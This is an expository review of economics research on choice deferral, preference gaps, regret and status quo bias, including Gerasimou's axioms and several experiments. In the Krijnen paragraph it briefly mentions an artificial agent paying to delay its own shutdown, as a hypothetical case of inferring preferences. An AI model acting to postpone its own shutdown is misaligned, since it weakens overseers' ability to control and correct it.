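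Sautua ran a follow-up experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in early 2015 that shows how such gambles worked. With known odds, participants named five numbers and won $10 if a ten-sided die landed on one of them. They chose between two such dice. With unknown odds, participants named a colour and won $10 if an assistant drew a ball of that colour from a bag of ten red and blue balls. They chose between two such bags, whose contents only the assistant knew. Participants earned $0.10 for switching, and they ticked a box whether they kept their gamble or switched.

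Fear of regret can outweigh the bonus in both conditions. Someone who fears regret may compare the result of switching with what the original die would have paid. There is one chance in four that the new die wins and the old one would have lost, a gain of $10.10, and one chance in four of the reverse, a loss of $9.90. Otherwise, the person gains $0.10 by switching. If the person weighs such losses more than about 1.04 times as heavily as gains, keeping the original die is the better choice.

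Bewley's rule predicts refusals to switch only for the bags. Someone who thinks each bag's chance of winning lies between 0.4 and 0.6 will keep the original bag, because it could be worth $6 and the other only $4.10 with the bonus. Caution about unknown odds would not make anyone keep the original bag, since its worst case is $4 and the other's is $4.10. Sautua therefore attributes the additional refusals with unknown odds to indecisiveness.

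| Share who kept the original gamble | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned at random (2017 study) | 31% | 49% |
| Picked by the participant (follow-up) | 47% | 61% |

Unknown odds raised the share by 18 percentage points in the first experiment and 14 in the second. The first experiment also had other conditions, and Sautua concluded from it that regret aversion and indecisiveness were equally important causes of inertia. The second had only 51 participants with known odds and 49 with unknown odds, and its difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (one-tailed p = 0.078).

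The table also shows that more participants kept their die or bag in the follow-up, where they had picked it themselves before hearing about the lottery. The increase was 16 points with known odds and 12 with unknown odds, though only the first was statistically significant at the 5% level. Picking a die doesn't change its odds, so a preference gap can't explain the increase. Sautua suggests that people expect to blame themselves more for abandoning something they chose.

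The case for indecisiveness depends on how participants thought about the bags. In the follow-up, they watched the assistant draw a number from 0 to 10 to set the number of red balls in each bag, with every number equally likely. Anyone who fully accounted for this would judge the chance of winning to be one half for either bag and would have no gap in their preferences. Sautua assumes participants reason this way when deriving predictions from theories of ambiguity aversion, but Bewley's rule predicts inertia only if they keep several probabilities in mind. That is psychologically plausible, because many people find it hard to reduce two stages of chance to one number. Regret may also be sharper when the odds are unknown, in which case some of the additional refusals would be due to regret. The review *The psychology of doing nothing* treats anticipated regret and difficulty in choosing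 as shared causes of status quo bias and choice deferral.

The results of the next stage of the follow-up fit Bewley's rule less well. Participants could replace their chosen gamble with a mixture that paid $5 for each of the two dice or bags that won. The mixture is not better than the original bag on every view of the chances. If the original bag has a 0.6 chance of winning and the other has a 0.4 chance, the original is worth $6 on average and the mixture $5. Bewley's rule therefore predicts that people who had kept their original bag would keep it again, and so does the regret theory. Yet 20 of the 30 participants who had kept their bag took the mixture, as did 13 of the 24 who had kept their die. Perhaps some people who could not rank the two bags welcomed a way to avoid choosing between them, but then they were not following a rule of keeping the status quo.

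The results of another experiment conflict with Sautua's on the central comparison. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* reports no bias when the odds were known for both options or unknown for both. The bias appeared only when the odds were known for one option and unknown for the other, whichever was the status quo. Gaps could still explain this if people treat two gambles with equally unknown odds as alike, and struggle only to compare a gamble whose odds are unknown with one whose odds are known. But then Sautua's participants should have had no trouble ranking two bags with equally unknown odds, and the bonus should have been enough to make them switch.

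## Paying to decide later: Danan and Ziegelmeyer's experiment

Sautua's participants already held a die or a bag, so by doing nothing they still ended up with a gamble. Someone who holds nothing can put off the choice instead, and may even pay to do so. Danan used this willingness to pay as a test for preference gaps. Write {x} for committing to x now, {y} for committing to y now, and {x, y} for keeping both available and choosing later. Danan's linking assumption is then:

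a person has a preference gap between x and y if and only if {x, y} ≻ {x} and {x, y} ≻ {y}

The assumption shifts attention from choices between options to choices between menus, because an observer can see whether someone postpones choosing between x and y but not whether she ranks them. Danan calls the assumption "reflecting-then-acting" because an undecided person is assumed to prefer thinking first.

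### The two sessions

Danan and the economist Anthony Ziegelmeyer tested completeness in this way and reported the work in *Are preferences incomplete?* (2004) and *Are preferences complete?* (2006). Each choice was between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. The options were this simple so that complexity would not be a reason to wait. Subjects signed up for two sessions, a week apart according to Dohmen and Gerasimou's *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (2024). In the first session, they could commit to an option or postpone the choice until the second.

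Subjects who committed at once could earn a small bonus, so postponing cost a little. Suppose the choice is between a sure £9 and a lottery that pays £4 or £16, with an extra 20p for committing now (the figures are invented). The 20p tests for indifference, as the £10 off the renter's flat did. An indifferent subject should commit and take it, while one with a preference gap may still wait.

An experimenter can also measure how far the indecision extends by varying the sure sum. Someone with complete preferences and nothing to learn switches from the lottery to the sure sum at a single point. Another subject might commit to the lottery when the sure sum is below £8, commit to the sure sum when it is above £9.50, and give up the bonus to postpone in between, so her range of indecision would be £1.50 wide. In *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, Feldman and Zhou (2022) planned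 a later experiment around such ranges.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer's measure of indecisiveness was significantly above zero and stable across safer and riskier lotteries. They concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Danan gives no figure for the measure's size in the published summary, and a statistically significant result is compatible with quite narrow ranges of indecision.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer also still found the usual dislike of risk after allowing for gaps. The subject with the £1.50 range cannot say exactly what her lottery is worth to her, but she still shows this dislike, because every value she considers possible is below the £10 the lottery pays on average.

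### What waiting is worth without a gap

Someone with complete preferences may also pay to postpone if she expects to learn something useful. Suppose a student can have either a concert ticket she can't resell or £5 in cash. Tomorrow she will hear whether she has to work on the evening of the concert, and she thinks either is equally likely. The ticket is worth £10 to her if she is free and nothing if she is not, so today it is worth £5 on average. If she waits, she can take the ticket if she is free and the cash if she is not. That is worth £7.50 on average, so she would pay up to £2.50 to postpone.

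This student can rank the ticket against any amount of cash. If she had to decide today, she would take the ticket if the cash offer was below £5 and the cash if it was above £5. The table shows what she would pay to wait at different cash offers.

| Cash offer | Best she can do today | Average value if she waits | Most she would pay to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £5 | £5.50 | £0.50 |
| £3 | £5 | £6.50 | £1.50 |
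| £5 | £5 | £7.50 | £2.50 |
| £7 | £7 | £8.50 | £1.50 |
| £9 | £9 | £9.50 | £0.50 |

In general, when utility is money, the value of waiting is

E[max(u(x), u(y))] − max(E[u(x)], E[u(y)])

The first term is what she gets on average by choosing after the news, and the second is what she gets by choosing before it. The difference is never negative, and it is positive whenever the news might change which option she should take.

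If the student were offered £0.50 for committing today, she would still postpone at every cash offer between £1 and £9. Under Danan's assumption, she would seem to have a range of indecision £8 wide, though she has no gap at all. Even if she will hear only a rumour about the work rota, with a 60% chance of being right, the ticket is worth £6 after good news and £4 after bad news. With £5 in cash as the alternative, waiting is worth £5.50 on average, so she would pay up to £0.50 to wait. A small bonus for committing therefore excludes only people who expect to learn almost nothing that matters to the choice.

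Danan and Ziegelmeyer's subjects faced a better-controlled choice than the student did, because they already knew the prizes and the chances. But they could still learn something about themselves in a week. Suppose a subject expects the lottery to be worth £10 to him if the week goes well and £8 if an unexpected bill arrives, with an even chance of each, so he values it at £9 today. If he were offered a sure £9, he would gain 50p on average by waiting, so he would give up a 20p bonus to wait. He would do the same for any sure sum between £8.40 and £9.60.

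One could reply that this man is indecisive because he does not yet know which option he will want. Danan has some sympathy for this view, and links the assumption to the traditional interpretation of a taste for flexibility, that people keep options open because they are uncertain about their own tastes. But a man can be uncertain about his future tastes without having a gap in his preferences. This man can say today what the lottery is worth to him, all things considered, and an extra penny on either side would decide the matter if he had to choose now. Neither is true of a subject with a gap, though both postpone the choice.

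A cleaner test would give people more time to decide but no new information. Dohmen and Gerasimou came close to this in an experiment with 308 people in Britain and Germany, who made 75 choices among money lotteries. They could answer "I'm not choosing now" and, if the computer drew that choice for payment, decide at the end of the same session. They learned nothing new about the lotteries in the meantime, and deferring cost them £0.50 or €0.50. People generally didn't defer often, and they did so mainly when no lottery was clearly better or when the lotteries were complicated.

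This pattern fits preference gaps, and a person waiting for news would have had little reason to defer. However, the fee applied only to the one choice in 75 that the computer drew for payment, so a deferral cost less than a penny on average. Dohmen and Gerasimou accept that some people may have deferred because finding their favourite lottery was too much effort. Deferring usually spared them that effort, since they had to return to a deferred choice only if it was drawn.

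*Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2015) reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost money and had no material benefit. The effect did not depend on how much the options conflicted. Importance does not explain the lottery results very well, since the stakes in a laboratory are small. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer gaps in preferences from postponed decisions about pensions or surgery, or from an artificial agent paying to delay its own shutdown.

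### Cettolin and Riedl's objection

The economists Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl made the general objection a decade after the experiment, in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2015). They point out that paying to postpone a choice reveals indecisiveness only if incomplete preferences are linked to preference for flexibility, meaning a liking for larger menus. They also call the experiment the only work in economics they know of that explicitly looks for incomplete preferences.

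People can also be indecisive without being willing to pay to defer. Ashraf, whose gap no further thought would close, has no reason to pay for another week. Someone else might find the choice so unpleasant that she would pay to get it over with. The test would miss both of them but count the student with the concert ticket, so the measured rate of indecisiveness could be too low or too high.

Cettolin and Riedl therefore designed a test that does not involve waiting. Subjects could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. One urn held an unknown mixture of red and black balls that stayed the same throughout. The other held a known mixture that changed by five balls in a hundred from one question to the next, so that over 21 questions it went from certain success to certain failure. In each question, subjects could pick an urn or let a fair random device pick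 for them. Anyone who values the unknown urn as a single number should be indifferent between the urns at most once, but about half of the subjects used the random device more than once.

When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a safe payment, hardly anyone used the device more than once. This casts doubt on Danan and Ziegelmeyer's result, because their subjects also compared sure sums with lotteries whose odds they knew. Bewley's rule predicts Cettolin and Riedl's result, because with known odds there is only one probability to consider. If people still have gaps in their preferences when they know the odds, the gaps must come from their tastes, for example from uncertainty about how much risk they are willing to bear.

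Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, found evidence of such gaps without using postponement or a random device. They let people say they didn't know how they ranked two gambles, and estimated what people liked only from their other answers. They then paid people according to that estimate, on a question nobody had been asked, so nobody had to settle a comparison they had left open. In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know, even though they could also say they ranked the two gambles exactly the same. The share was 37% among new subjects who were told the odds.

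But people gave the answer in only 2–3% of comparisons. At that rate, a person with a list of twenty would leave about half a comparison open on average, so it is not surprising that few of Cettolin and Riedl's subjects asked for the random device twice. The device also offers less than postponement, because it gives people no time to think. It seems likely that some people have gaps in their preferences between simple lotteries with known odds, as Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded, but that these gaps are uncommon.

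The newer tests also rely on assumptions. A person may randomise because they like to, or to hedge against an urn with unknown contents. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) try to address this by working out which choices any of several broad classes of complete preferences would allow, and counting only choices outside that set as evidence of incomplete preferences. They find that flexible models of complete preferences often cannot explain the choices that violate the standard theory. This is better evidence than postponement because it does not depend on what people expect to learn.

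### When in doubt, leave options open

Danan's assumption concerns one pair of options at a time. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert ask what happens when someone applies a similar rule to every choice. In *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, the agent has two rankings of menus. One is complete and describes what the agent actually chooses. The other contains only the comparisons the agent is sure of, so it may have gaps. The rule that connects them is to leave options open whenever in doubt.

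They add two standard conditions. Continuity requires that a tiny change to a menu does not reverse a clear preference. Independence requires the ranking of two menus to stay the same when the agent mixes both with a third menu in the same proportions. Suppose you pick menu A or menu B, and then a coin toss decides whether you choose from that menu or from menu C. Your preference between A and B should not depend on what is in C. By the same reasoning, if you are in doubt between A and B, you are also in doubt between the two mixtures, so doubt about one pair of menus implies doubt about many others.

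Under these conditions, Pejsachowicz and Toussaert prove that even the smallest amount of indecisiveness forces the agent to have a preference for flexibility throughout:

if B contains every option in A, then B ≽ A

The ranking is weak, so the agent need not pay for every extra option, but it never strictly prefers to have fewer. This holds even for menus unrelated to the original doubt. For example, a woman who follows the rule and cannot rank two lotteries would never pay to keep cake off the dinner menu, however much she feared eating it.

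The theorem is more useful for ruling out an explanation of postponement than for confirming one. It shows that indecisive people like flexibility, but people who like flexibility need not be indecisive. In 1979 the economist David Kreps modelled people who prefer larger menus because they expect to learn their tastes before choosing, and such people can have a complete ranking of the options. But if a person pays to postpone a choice between lotteries and also pays to avoid temptation at dinner, her postponement cannot come from this rule, unless she violates independence or continuity. An observer also can't estimate how many gaps a person's preferences have from the range of situations in which she likes flexibility, because one small gap is enough to make her like it in all of them.

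Many people probably want both flexibility and restraint. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two motives in decisions about disclosing personal data. People who are uncertain should keep the decision open, while those who fear temptation should commit in advance. On average, participants valued flexibility more, though only a minority would have paid for it. These averages cannot show whether the same person wants flexibility in one choice and restraint in another, which is what matters for the theorem.

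Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, designed an experiment to look for such mixtures within individuals. Their main hypothesis is that a person's attitude to having a choice depends on whether the options are hard to compare and on when that difficulty will be resolved. If so, a person with a gap in her preferences may pay to wait if she expects to make up her mind by the deadline, but pay to avoid the choice if she expects to still be just as torn.

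## Choosing only when there is a best option: Gerasimou's theory of rational deferral

The economist Thomas Schelling once found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop. He had trouble choosing between them and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) tell this story in *Reason-based choice* to illustrate their view that people look for reasons to justify a choice to themselves and others.

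An agent with a complete ranking could not behave like this without changing its mind. If it ranks both the red and the blue encyclopedia above buying neither, it must also rank one at least as high as the other, so it would buy one of them. Yet Schelling does not seem confused. In a 2018 theory, Gerasimou treats such behaviour as the consistent policy of someone whose preferences are incomplete.

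### The rule and its four axioms

Gerasimou calls the policy "maximally dominant choice". The agent takes a best option if the menu has one and otherwise takes nothing:

C(A) = {x ∈ A : x ≿ y for every y in A}

Here ≿ is transitive but may leave some pairs of options unranked, so the set on the right can be empty. Schelling does not rank the red and blue encyclopedias against each other, so neither is best and he leaves with nothing. The renter would take the near flat if the only other option were the expensive one, but if the light flat were also available, she would take none of the three.

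Four axioms describe the choices of such an agent:

- Desirability: the agent accepts any option offered on its own. For every x, C({x}) = {x}.
- WARP: if the agent chooses x over y in one menu, it never chooses y where x is available.
- Contraction Consistency: if the agent would take x from a menu, it would also take x from any smaller menu that still contains it. If x ∈ C(A) and x ∈ B ⊂ A, then x ∈ C(B).
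- Strong Expansion: if the agent would take x from a menu that contains y, and would take y from a second menu, it would take x from the two menus combined. If x ∈ C(A), y ∈ A and y ∈ C(B), then x ∈ C(A ∪ B).

In textbook theory, Contraction Consistency follows from WARP because the agent always has to choose something. If the agent may choose nothing, it could accept the near flat from a list of three, then refuse both flats when the list is cut to the near flat and one other. This behaviour is odd but doesn't violate WARP, so the theory needs a separate axiom to exclude it.

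Gerasimou proves that an agent satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a reflexive and transitive ranking ≿ for which the rule above gives its choices, and that this ranking is unique. The proof builds the ranking from the agent's choices, defining x ≿ y to mean that the agent would take x from some menu that contains y. By Desirability, each option is at least as good as itself, so the ranking is reflexive. To show that it is transitive, the proof considers an agent that takes x from a menu A containing y, and y from a menu B containing z. By Strong Expansion the agent takes x from A ∪ B, and by Contraction Consistency it then takes x from {x, z}, so x ≿ z.

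The last step is to show that the agent takes x from a menu A exactly when x is at least as good as every option in A. If the agent takes x from A, this holds by definition. Conversely, suppose x is at least as good as every option in A. Then, for each option in A, the agent takes x from some menu containing that option. By Strong Expansion, the agent also takes x from the union of these menus. Since the union includes all of A, Contraction Consistency implies that the agent takes x from A.

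This argument doesn't use WARP, which follows from Contraction Consistency and Strong Expansion. Suppose an agent took x but not y from A, and took y from a menu B that contained x. By Strong Expansion it would take y from A ∪ B, and by Contraction Consistency it would then take y from A, which it did not. Gerasimou's 2016 working paper gives an example meant to show that WARP is independent of the other three axioms, but the example violates Strong Expansion, because its agent would take either w or x from {w, x} but takes only x from {w, x, z}. The theorem is unaffected, and an observer who has checked the other three axioms doesn't need to check WARP.

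### Telling a gap from indifference

The theory yields a test that uses only the agent's choices:

- The agent prefers x to y if it takes x, and would not take y, from some menu that contains both.
- It is indifferent between them if it is sometimes willing to take one while the other is available, and is then always willing to take either.
- It has a preference gap between them if it never takes either while the other is available.

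If an agent satisfies the axioms, its response to the menu {x, y} shows how it compares x and y, and larger menus are needed only to check that the axioms hold. The agent chooses only x if it prefers x, chooses only y if it prefers y, is willing to choose either if it is indifferent, and defers if it cannot compare them.

| Options the agent would take from {x, y} | The agent has |
|---|---|
| only x | a strict preference for x |
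| only y | a strict preference for y |
| either | indifference |
| neither | a preference gap |

A forced choice removes the last row. Without it, an indecisive agent has to give one of the other three answers.

The third row is harder to observe than the fourth. Gerasimou follows David Kreps in reading C(A) = {x, y} to mean that the consumer would be happy with either, although she takes only one. A shop's records would show that she bought the red encyclopedia, but she could have preferred it or been indifferent. If the theory is true of her, though, buying either one rules out a gap, and leaving with nothing reveals one. So an observer who wants only to find gaps needs just one choice from each pair.

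To observe indifference as well, an experiment must let people tick more than one item, as Gerasimou's gift-card experiment did. People who had ticked some but not all of the items on the menu drawn for payment made a final choice from that menu, and they lost part of their cash if they chose an item they had not ticked. This gave them a reason to tick everything they might be happy with. However, they had to tick at least one item, so people with gaps could not show them. An experiment that let people tick several items or none could, in principle, fill in all four rows.

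Bernheim and Rangel proposed a simpler way of inferring preferences, which treats x as better than y if the agent never chooses y when x is available. Deferral can also make this test give contradictory results. Schelling buys neither encyclopedia when both the red and the blue are available, so by this standard each would be better than the other. Gerasimou's test avoids the problem by also requiring that the agent sometimes chooses x over y.

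Eliaz and Ok had already proposed a test for gaps, but for an agent that always chooses something and settles for undominated options. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) explain the idea behind it in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*. The idea, which resembles Mandler's test, is that someone who is truly indifferent between two options ranks them the same way against every third option. The renter does not rank the light and dear flats the same way against the near flat, which is better than the dear one but not better than the light one.

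The renter violates WARP because she accepts the expensive flat alongside the light one but not when the near one is also available. Eliaz and Ok therefore replace WARP with a weaker axiom, the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority. For an agent that always chooses something, WARP requires it to accept an option from a menu if it has accepted that option elsewhere when any one of the options it accepts from this menu was available. The weaker axiom requires this only if the agent has done so for every option it accepts from this menu. The renter accepts the expensive flat when the light one is available but not when the near one is, so the weaker axiom allows her to reject it when all three are available.

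The two tests therefore need different evidence. Eliaz and Ok's test detects a gap only through a violation of WARP, which an agent following Gerasimou's rule never commits. Their test also needs a third option that is better or worse than one of the pair but not the other. If the near flat and the light flat were the only flats in the world, their regularity condition would class the renter as indifferent. Gerasimou's test needs no third option, but the person must be free to decline and have no other reason for declining.

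Ok and Tserenjigmid extend the older test to people who choose differently on different occasions. Suppose the renter picks the light flat half the time when the alternative is either the near flat or the expensive one, but always picks the near flat over the expensive one. Indifference cannot explain this, since it would make the near and expensive flats equally good, so a gap in the renter's preferences is the more natural explanation. However, the test depends only on whether a person ever chooses an option, however rarely. Someone who occasionally picks each option on every menu by mistake would pass as indifferent among all of them. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat the condition as necessary but not sufficient for indifference.

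### Poor options and long menus

Gerasimou has a separate model for each of the two rival causes of deferral, poor options and too much to consider. In both models, the agent has complete preferences.

In the model of unattractive options, the agent compares the best option on the menu with a fixed threshold x*, which need not be on the menu. It takes the best option if it strictly prefers that option to x*, and otherwise takes nothing. A worker who accepts a job only if it pays more than her benefits behaves this way.

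In the overload model, each menu A has a complexity ψ(A), which never falls when options are added. The agent takes the best option if ψ(A) is at most some limit n, and otherwise takes nothing. Complexity may be the number of options or the time needed to examine them. Gerasimou quotes a former shoe salesman whose employers told him never to show a customer more than three pairs, because a customer who saw more would not be able to decide on any.

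All three models satisfy WARP and Contraction Consistency, so an observer has to separate them by other axioms:

| Axiom | Indecisiveness | Nothing good enough | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability: the agent accepts any option offered alone | yes | no | yes |
| Contractive Undesirability: if it takes nothing from a menu, it takes nothing from any part of that menu | no | yes | no |
| Deferral Monotonicity: if it takes nothing from a menu, it takes nothing from any larger menu that includes it | no | no | yes |
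| Strong Expansion | yes | yes | no |

Overload can lead to violations of Strong Expansion. For example, a customer who is overloaded by more than two options might take x from {x, y} and y from {y, z}, but nothing from {x, y, z}.

The table suggests two checks. An experimenter can offer each option alone, and if the agent accepts every one, lack of appeal does not explain why it declined them together. The experimenter can also add an outstanding option to a menu from which the agent took nothing. An indecisive agent takes the new option because the menu now has a best one, while an overloaded agent still declines. Schelling's story passes the first check but contains no equivalent of the second, so he may have found comparing two encyclopedias too much work.

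Gerasimou gives a pattern of choices among four options that either indecisiveness or overload can explain. Suppose the shop stocks the new and old editions of the red encyclopedia (w and x) and of the blue one (y and z). A customer would buy any of the four if it were the only one there. He takes w from {w, x} and y from {y, z}, and takes nothing from any other menu of two or more.

Indecisiveness explains this if he prefers each new edition to the old edition of the same work but cannot rank any red volume against any blue one. Overload explains it if comparing two editions of one work is within his limit and every other comparison exceeds it. Complexity then cannot mean the number of options, since {w, x} and {w, y} both contain two. It has to mean something like the effort of comparing different works, and an overloaded customer of this kind is hard to distinguish from an indecisive one.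 The overload model gives him a complete ranking of red against blue, but none of his choices reveal it.

Now suppose that w is an encyclopedia that beats the other three in every respect. The customer takes w whenever it is available and takes nothing from any other menu of two or more. Indecisiveness can explain this if he prefers w to each of the others but cannot rank x, y and z against one another. The overload model cannot explain it. If {x, y} is too complex for him, then {w, x, y}, which adds an option, should be too, yet he chooses from it, in violation of Deferral Monotonicity.

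The second pattern is good evidence against overload as Gerasimou defines it, but a looser kind of overload could also produce it. A customer too impatient to compare encyclopedias might still notice one that is obviously better. Gerasimou acknowledges that Deferral Monotonicity can fail for this reason, and defends it by arguing that finding the outstanding option may take too much effort. This defence is more convincing when the customer faces a list of two hundred pension funds than when there are three books on a table.

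Gaps in an agent's preferences can explain why it defers when a menu is long. As a menu grows, it becomes more likely to contain options that the agent cannot rank, and so less likely to have a best one. Gerasimou uses this to explain why people sometimes buy less from a larger selection, and why the effect disappears when one option is clearly the best.

The three models don't cover every reason for leaving a shop without buying anything. Other reasons Gerasimou lists include searching for other options, procrastinating and drawing conclusions from the options on offer. For example, Schelling might have meant to try another bookshop, in which case his choice would not have been evidence of gaps in his preferences.

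### Whether taking nothing counts as a choice

One could object that leaving the shop is itself a choice. If we add going home without an encyclopedia, d, to every menu, Schelling chooses the red encyclopedia from {red, d} but d from {red, blue, d}. This breaks WARP, because he chooses d from the second menu even though it includes the red encyclopedia, which he chose over d from the first. So the claim that he is perfectly consistent depends on recording his deferral as an empty set.

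The same change makes an overloaded agent break WARP, but it makes no difference to an agent with a threshold, because d then takes the place of x*. The agent with a threshold ranks d above some options and below others, and this ranking is the same on every menu.

The way deferrals are recorded also affects measurements of rationality. A common measure, the Houtman–Maks index, is the smallest number of choices that an economist must discard before the rest fit a complete ranking. For the customer who buys w whenever it is there, all 15 menus fit without discarding any choices if his deferrals are recorded as empty sets and the ranking may have gaps. If d is an ordinary option and the ranking must be complete, the economist has to discard at least three choices. The only way to discard just three is to rank d above x, y and z, and to treat his willingness to buy each of them when it was the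 only one on offer as a mistake. The economist would then wrongly conclude that he would rather buy nothing than buy any of these three encyclopedias.

Gerasimou argues that using the empty set keeps the consistent part of such behaviour visible. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) applies the idea to experimental data and finds that, for people who defer, maximally dominant choice often explains behaviour better than a complete ranking does.

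Gerasimou concedes that whether the agent's behaviour as a whole is rational is partly a philosophical question. The agent can be consistent whenever it does choose and still be harmed by deferring. A seller could make Schelling go without an encyclopedia by offering him a second one, even though he thinks either is better than none. Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks for the same reason. An agent that follows Bewley's rule avoids this problem, because it leaves its status quo whenever something is better on every view.

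One reply is that people sometimes decline to choose because they expect to blame themselves if they later regret their choice. Gerasimou cites evidence for this from a 1998 study by Mary Frances Luce. But if Schelling cares about the expected regret, leaving with nothing may be better for him overall than buying either encyclopedia. A complete ranking of outcomes that include regret would then explain his behaviour, and his deferral would no longer be evidence of a gap in his preferences.

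The rule is easier to defend when the agent has to satisfy several people. Gerasimou applies it to a planner who adopts a policy only if every member of society finds it at least as good as each alternative. In the community of Anna, Basel and Cora, such a planner would plant the trees, since Anna prefers them and the other two are indifferent. If Basel preferred the playground, the planner would do nothing. Whether that is wise depends on how bad it would be to have neither trees nor a playground.

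### Deferring now and choosing later

Deferral costs much less if it is temporary. Gerasimou therefore extends the theory to two periods, with the agent facing the same menus in both. Write C₁ for its choices in the first period and C₂ for its choices in the second. The axioms for a single period still apply, and there are two new ones:

- Eventual Nonemptiness: the agent takes something from every menu in the second period, so C₂(A) is never empty.
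- Sequential Choice Consistency: whatever it would take in the first period, it would also take in the second. If x ∈ C₁(A), then x ∈ C₂(A).

The agent then behaves as if it had a ranking with gaps in the first period and a complete ranking in the second. If it ranked one option at least as good as another in the first period, it still does in the second. The axioms allow a strict preference to weaken into indifference, but not to reverse.

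The shopkeeper shows how this works with Bewley's sets of probabilities. Suppose he has no bet yet and must choose between the rain bet and the mirror bet by tomorrow morning. He thinks the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6, and each bet is better for some values in that range, so he defers today. By morning he has settled on 0.55. The rain bet is now worth £1.90 to him and the mirror bet £0.10, so he takes the rain bet.

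If the rain bet had come with a sure £4, he would have taken it at once, because it would then have been better than the mirror bet at every chance from 0.4 to 0.6. He would also have taken it in the morning, whichever value in that range he had settled on. An observer can therefore test the extension by checking whether people reverse the choices they made at once, which they should not do, though they may go either way on the ones they put off.

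The theory does not specify how a gap in preferences closes. The shopkeeper may have heard a forecast, in which case his gap was tentative. Ashraf, whose gap is assertive, would also have to act when time ran out, but he would pick one of the two rescues without having learned that it was better. Both men would satisfy the axioms, and an observer who saw only the second period would conclude that both had complete preferences.

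### Two later models

Gerasimou (2026), in *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option*, presents a probabilistic version. Each option has a positive value û, and the probability that the agent takes option a from menu A is

(û(a) / sum of û over all options in A)^p

where p is at least 1. The agent takes nothing with whatever probability remains. When p = 2, one can imagine a person who makes two separate and somewhat random judgements of the menu, and takes an option only if both judgements favour it.

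This person always takes an option offered alone. From two options of equal value, she takes each with probability 1/4, and so takes nothing half the time. With a third option of the same value, she takes nothing two-thirds of the time. If the third option is ten times as valuable as each of the others, she takes nothing about 29% of the time. Like the 2018 theory, this model allows deferral to rise with the number of options and fall when one option is clearly the best.

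The model is less useful for telling gaps from indifference. Every option has a single value, so the options are completely ranked. With two options, the agent defers most often when their values are equal. In the 2018 theory, by contrast, an agent that finds two options equally good chooses one of them rather than deferring.

Giarlotta, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Pressure on Fundamental Choices*, study people torn between what they want and what those around them do. In the first period, such a person cannot weigh the two considerations against each other. He discards any option if another is better on one consideration and at least as good on the other, and he puts off the final choice. In the second period, he chooses from the remaining options, also considering what he expects his group to do in future.

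Suppose a young man would like six more years of education and his friends typically take two (the figures are invented). More than six years would suit him less and set him further apart from his friends, so he shortlists two to six. A year later, he expects ten years to become normal. Seven would now be his best choice, but he has already discarded it. Giarlotta and colleagues show that indecisiveness and deferral can cause social losses in this way. The harm here comes from discarding options before the doubt is resolved. The agent in Gerasimou's two-period theory never does this, because its menus stay the same while it waits.

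## Experiments that let people decline to choose

In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported that people put off a decision more often when each of two options is better in some respect than when one is clearly better overall. The comparison is useful because people face two options in both cases, so someone who is tired or hopes to find something better elsewhere has much the same reason to defer in each. But conflict could also make people with complete preferences defer more, because working out which of two almost equally good options is better takes effort and gains little.

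An experimenter has to watch the same person choose from many overlapping menus to find out whether that person's refusals to choose fit a ranking that leaves some options uncompared. Economists have done this at the University of St Andrews, first with headsets and later with gift cards.

### Five headsets

For *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues picked five headsets that cost about the same but were hard to compare. For example, the only wireless one came from a little-known brand. Participants saw 26 menus, one for every combination of two to five headsets. A forced group had to choose one headset from each menu, while a free group could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

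At the end, the computer randomly picked one menu for each participant, who then made a final choice from it. One in four participants received the headset they chose. They paid a fee if they had deferred at that menu, and a larger fee if they had changed their minds.

| | First experiment (2013–14) | Second experiment (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | £7 | £8 |
| Fee for having deferred | £1 | £0.50 |
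| Fee for changing an earlier choice | £4 | £6 |
| Could try the headsets before the final choice | yes | no |
| Participants analysed, forced group | 75 | 53 |
| Participants analysed, free group | 86 | 68 |
| Average number of menus deferred, free group | 3.8 | 4.8 |

Since only winners paid, and only for the menu drawn, each deferral cost less than a penny on average. The larger fee for switching later gives even people with complete preferences a reason to defer. In the second experiment, someone who thought they had more than a one-in-twelve chance of later paying £6 to switch would expect to save money by deferring for 50p. Nobody in that experiment learned anything new about the headsets, but people can change their minds without new information.

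About 35% of the free group deferred at least once, and those participants deferred at nearly half of the menus. In the first experiment, they may have been paying to try the headsets. If that had been the main reason, deferral should have fallen in the second experiment, which offered no trial, but it did not. However, the second experiment also halved the fee for deferring and raised the fee for switching, which may have offset the loss of the trial.

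The first experiment also offered each headset on its own. Declining it made no sense, because the participant would end up with the same headset and less money, but 58 people in the free group did this at least once. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them from the analysis, because it was unclear what their other deferrals meant. A preference gap can't explain refusing a single option, so these people must have had some other reason, such as confusion or a dislike of committing. Counting them would raise the share of the free group who ever deferred from about 30% to nearly 60%. The second experiment had no menus with a single headset, so its deferrers probably include similar people.

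Leaving deferrals aside, 71% of the free group never violated WARP, compared with 57% of the forced group. But the free group made fewer choices, so its members had fewer chances to contradict themselves. To allow for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated random choices from the menus where each participant had made a choice. About 10% of the simulated free group and almost none of the simulated forced group were perfectly consistent. Subtracting these rates leaves 61% and 57%, which reduces the difference from 14 percentage points to 4. A further experiment, with pairs of lotteries, found no significant overall difference in consistency between the groups.

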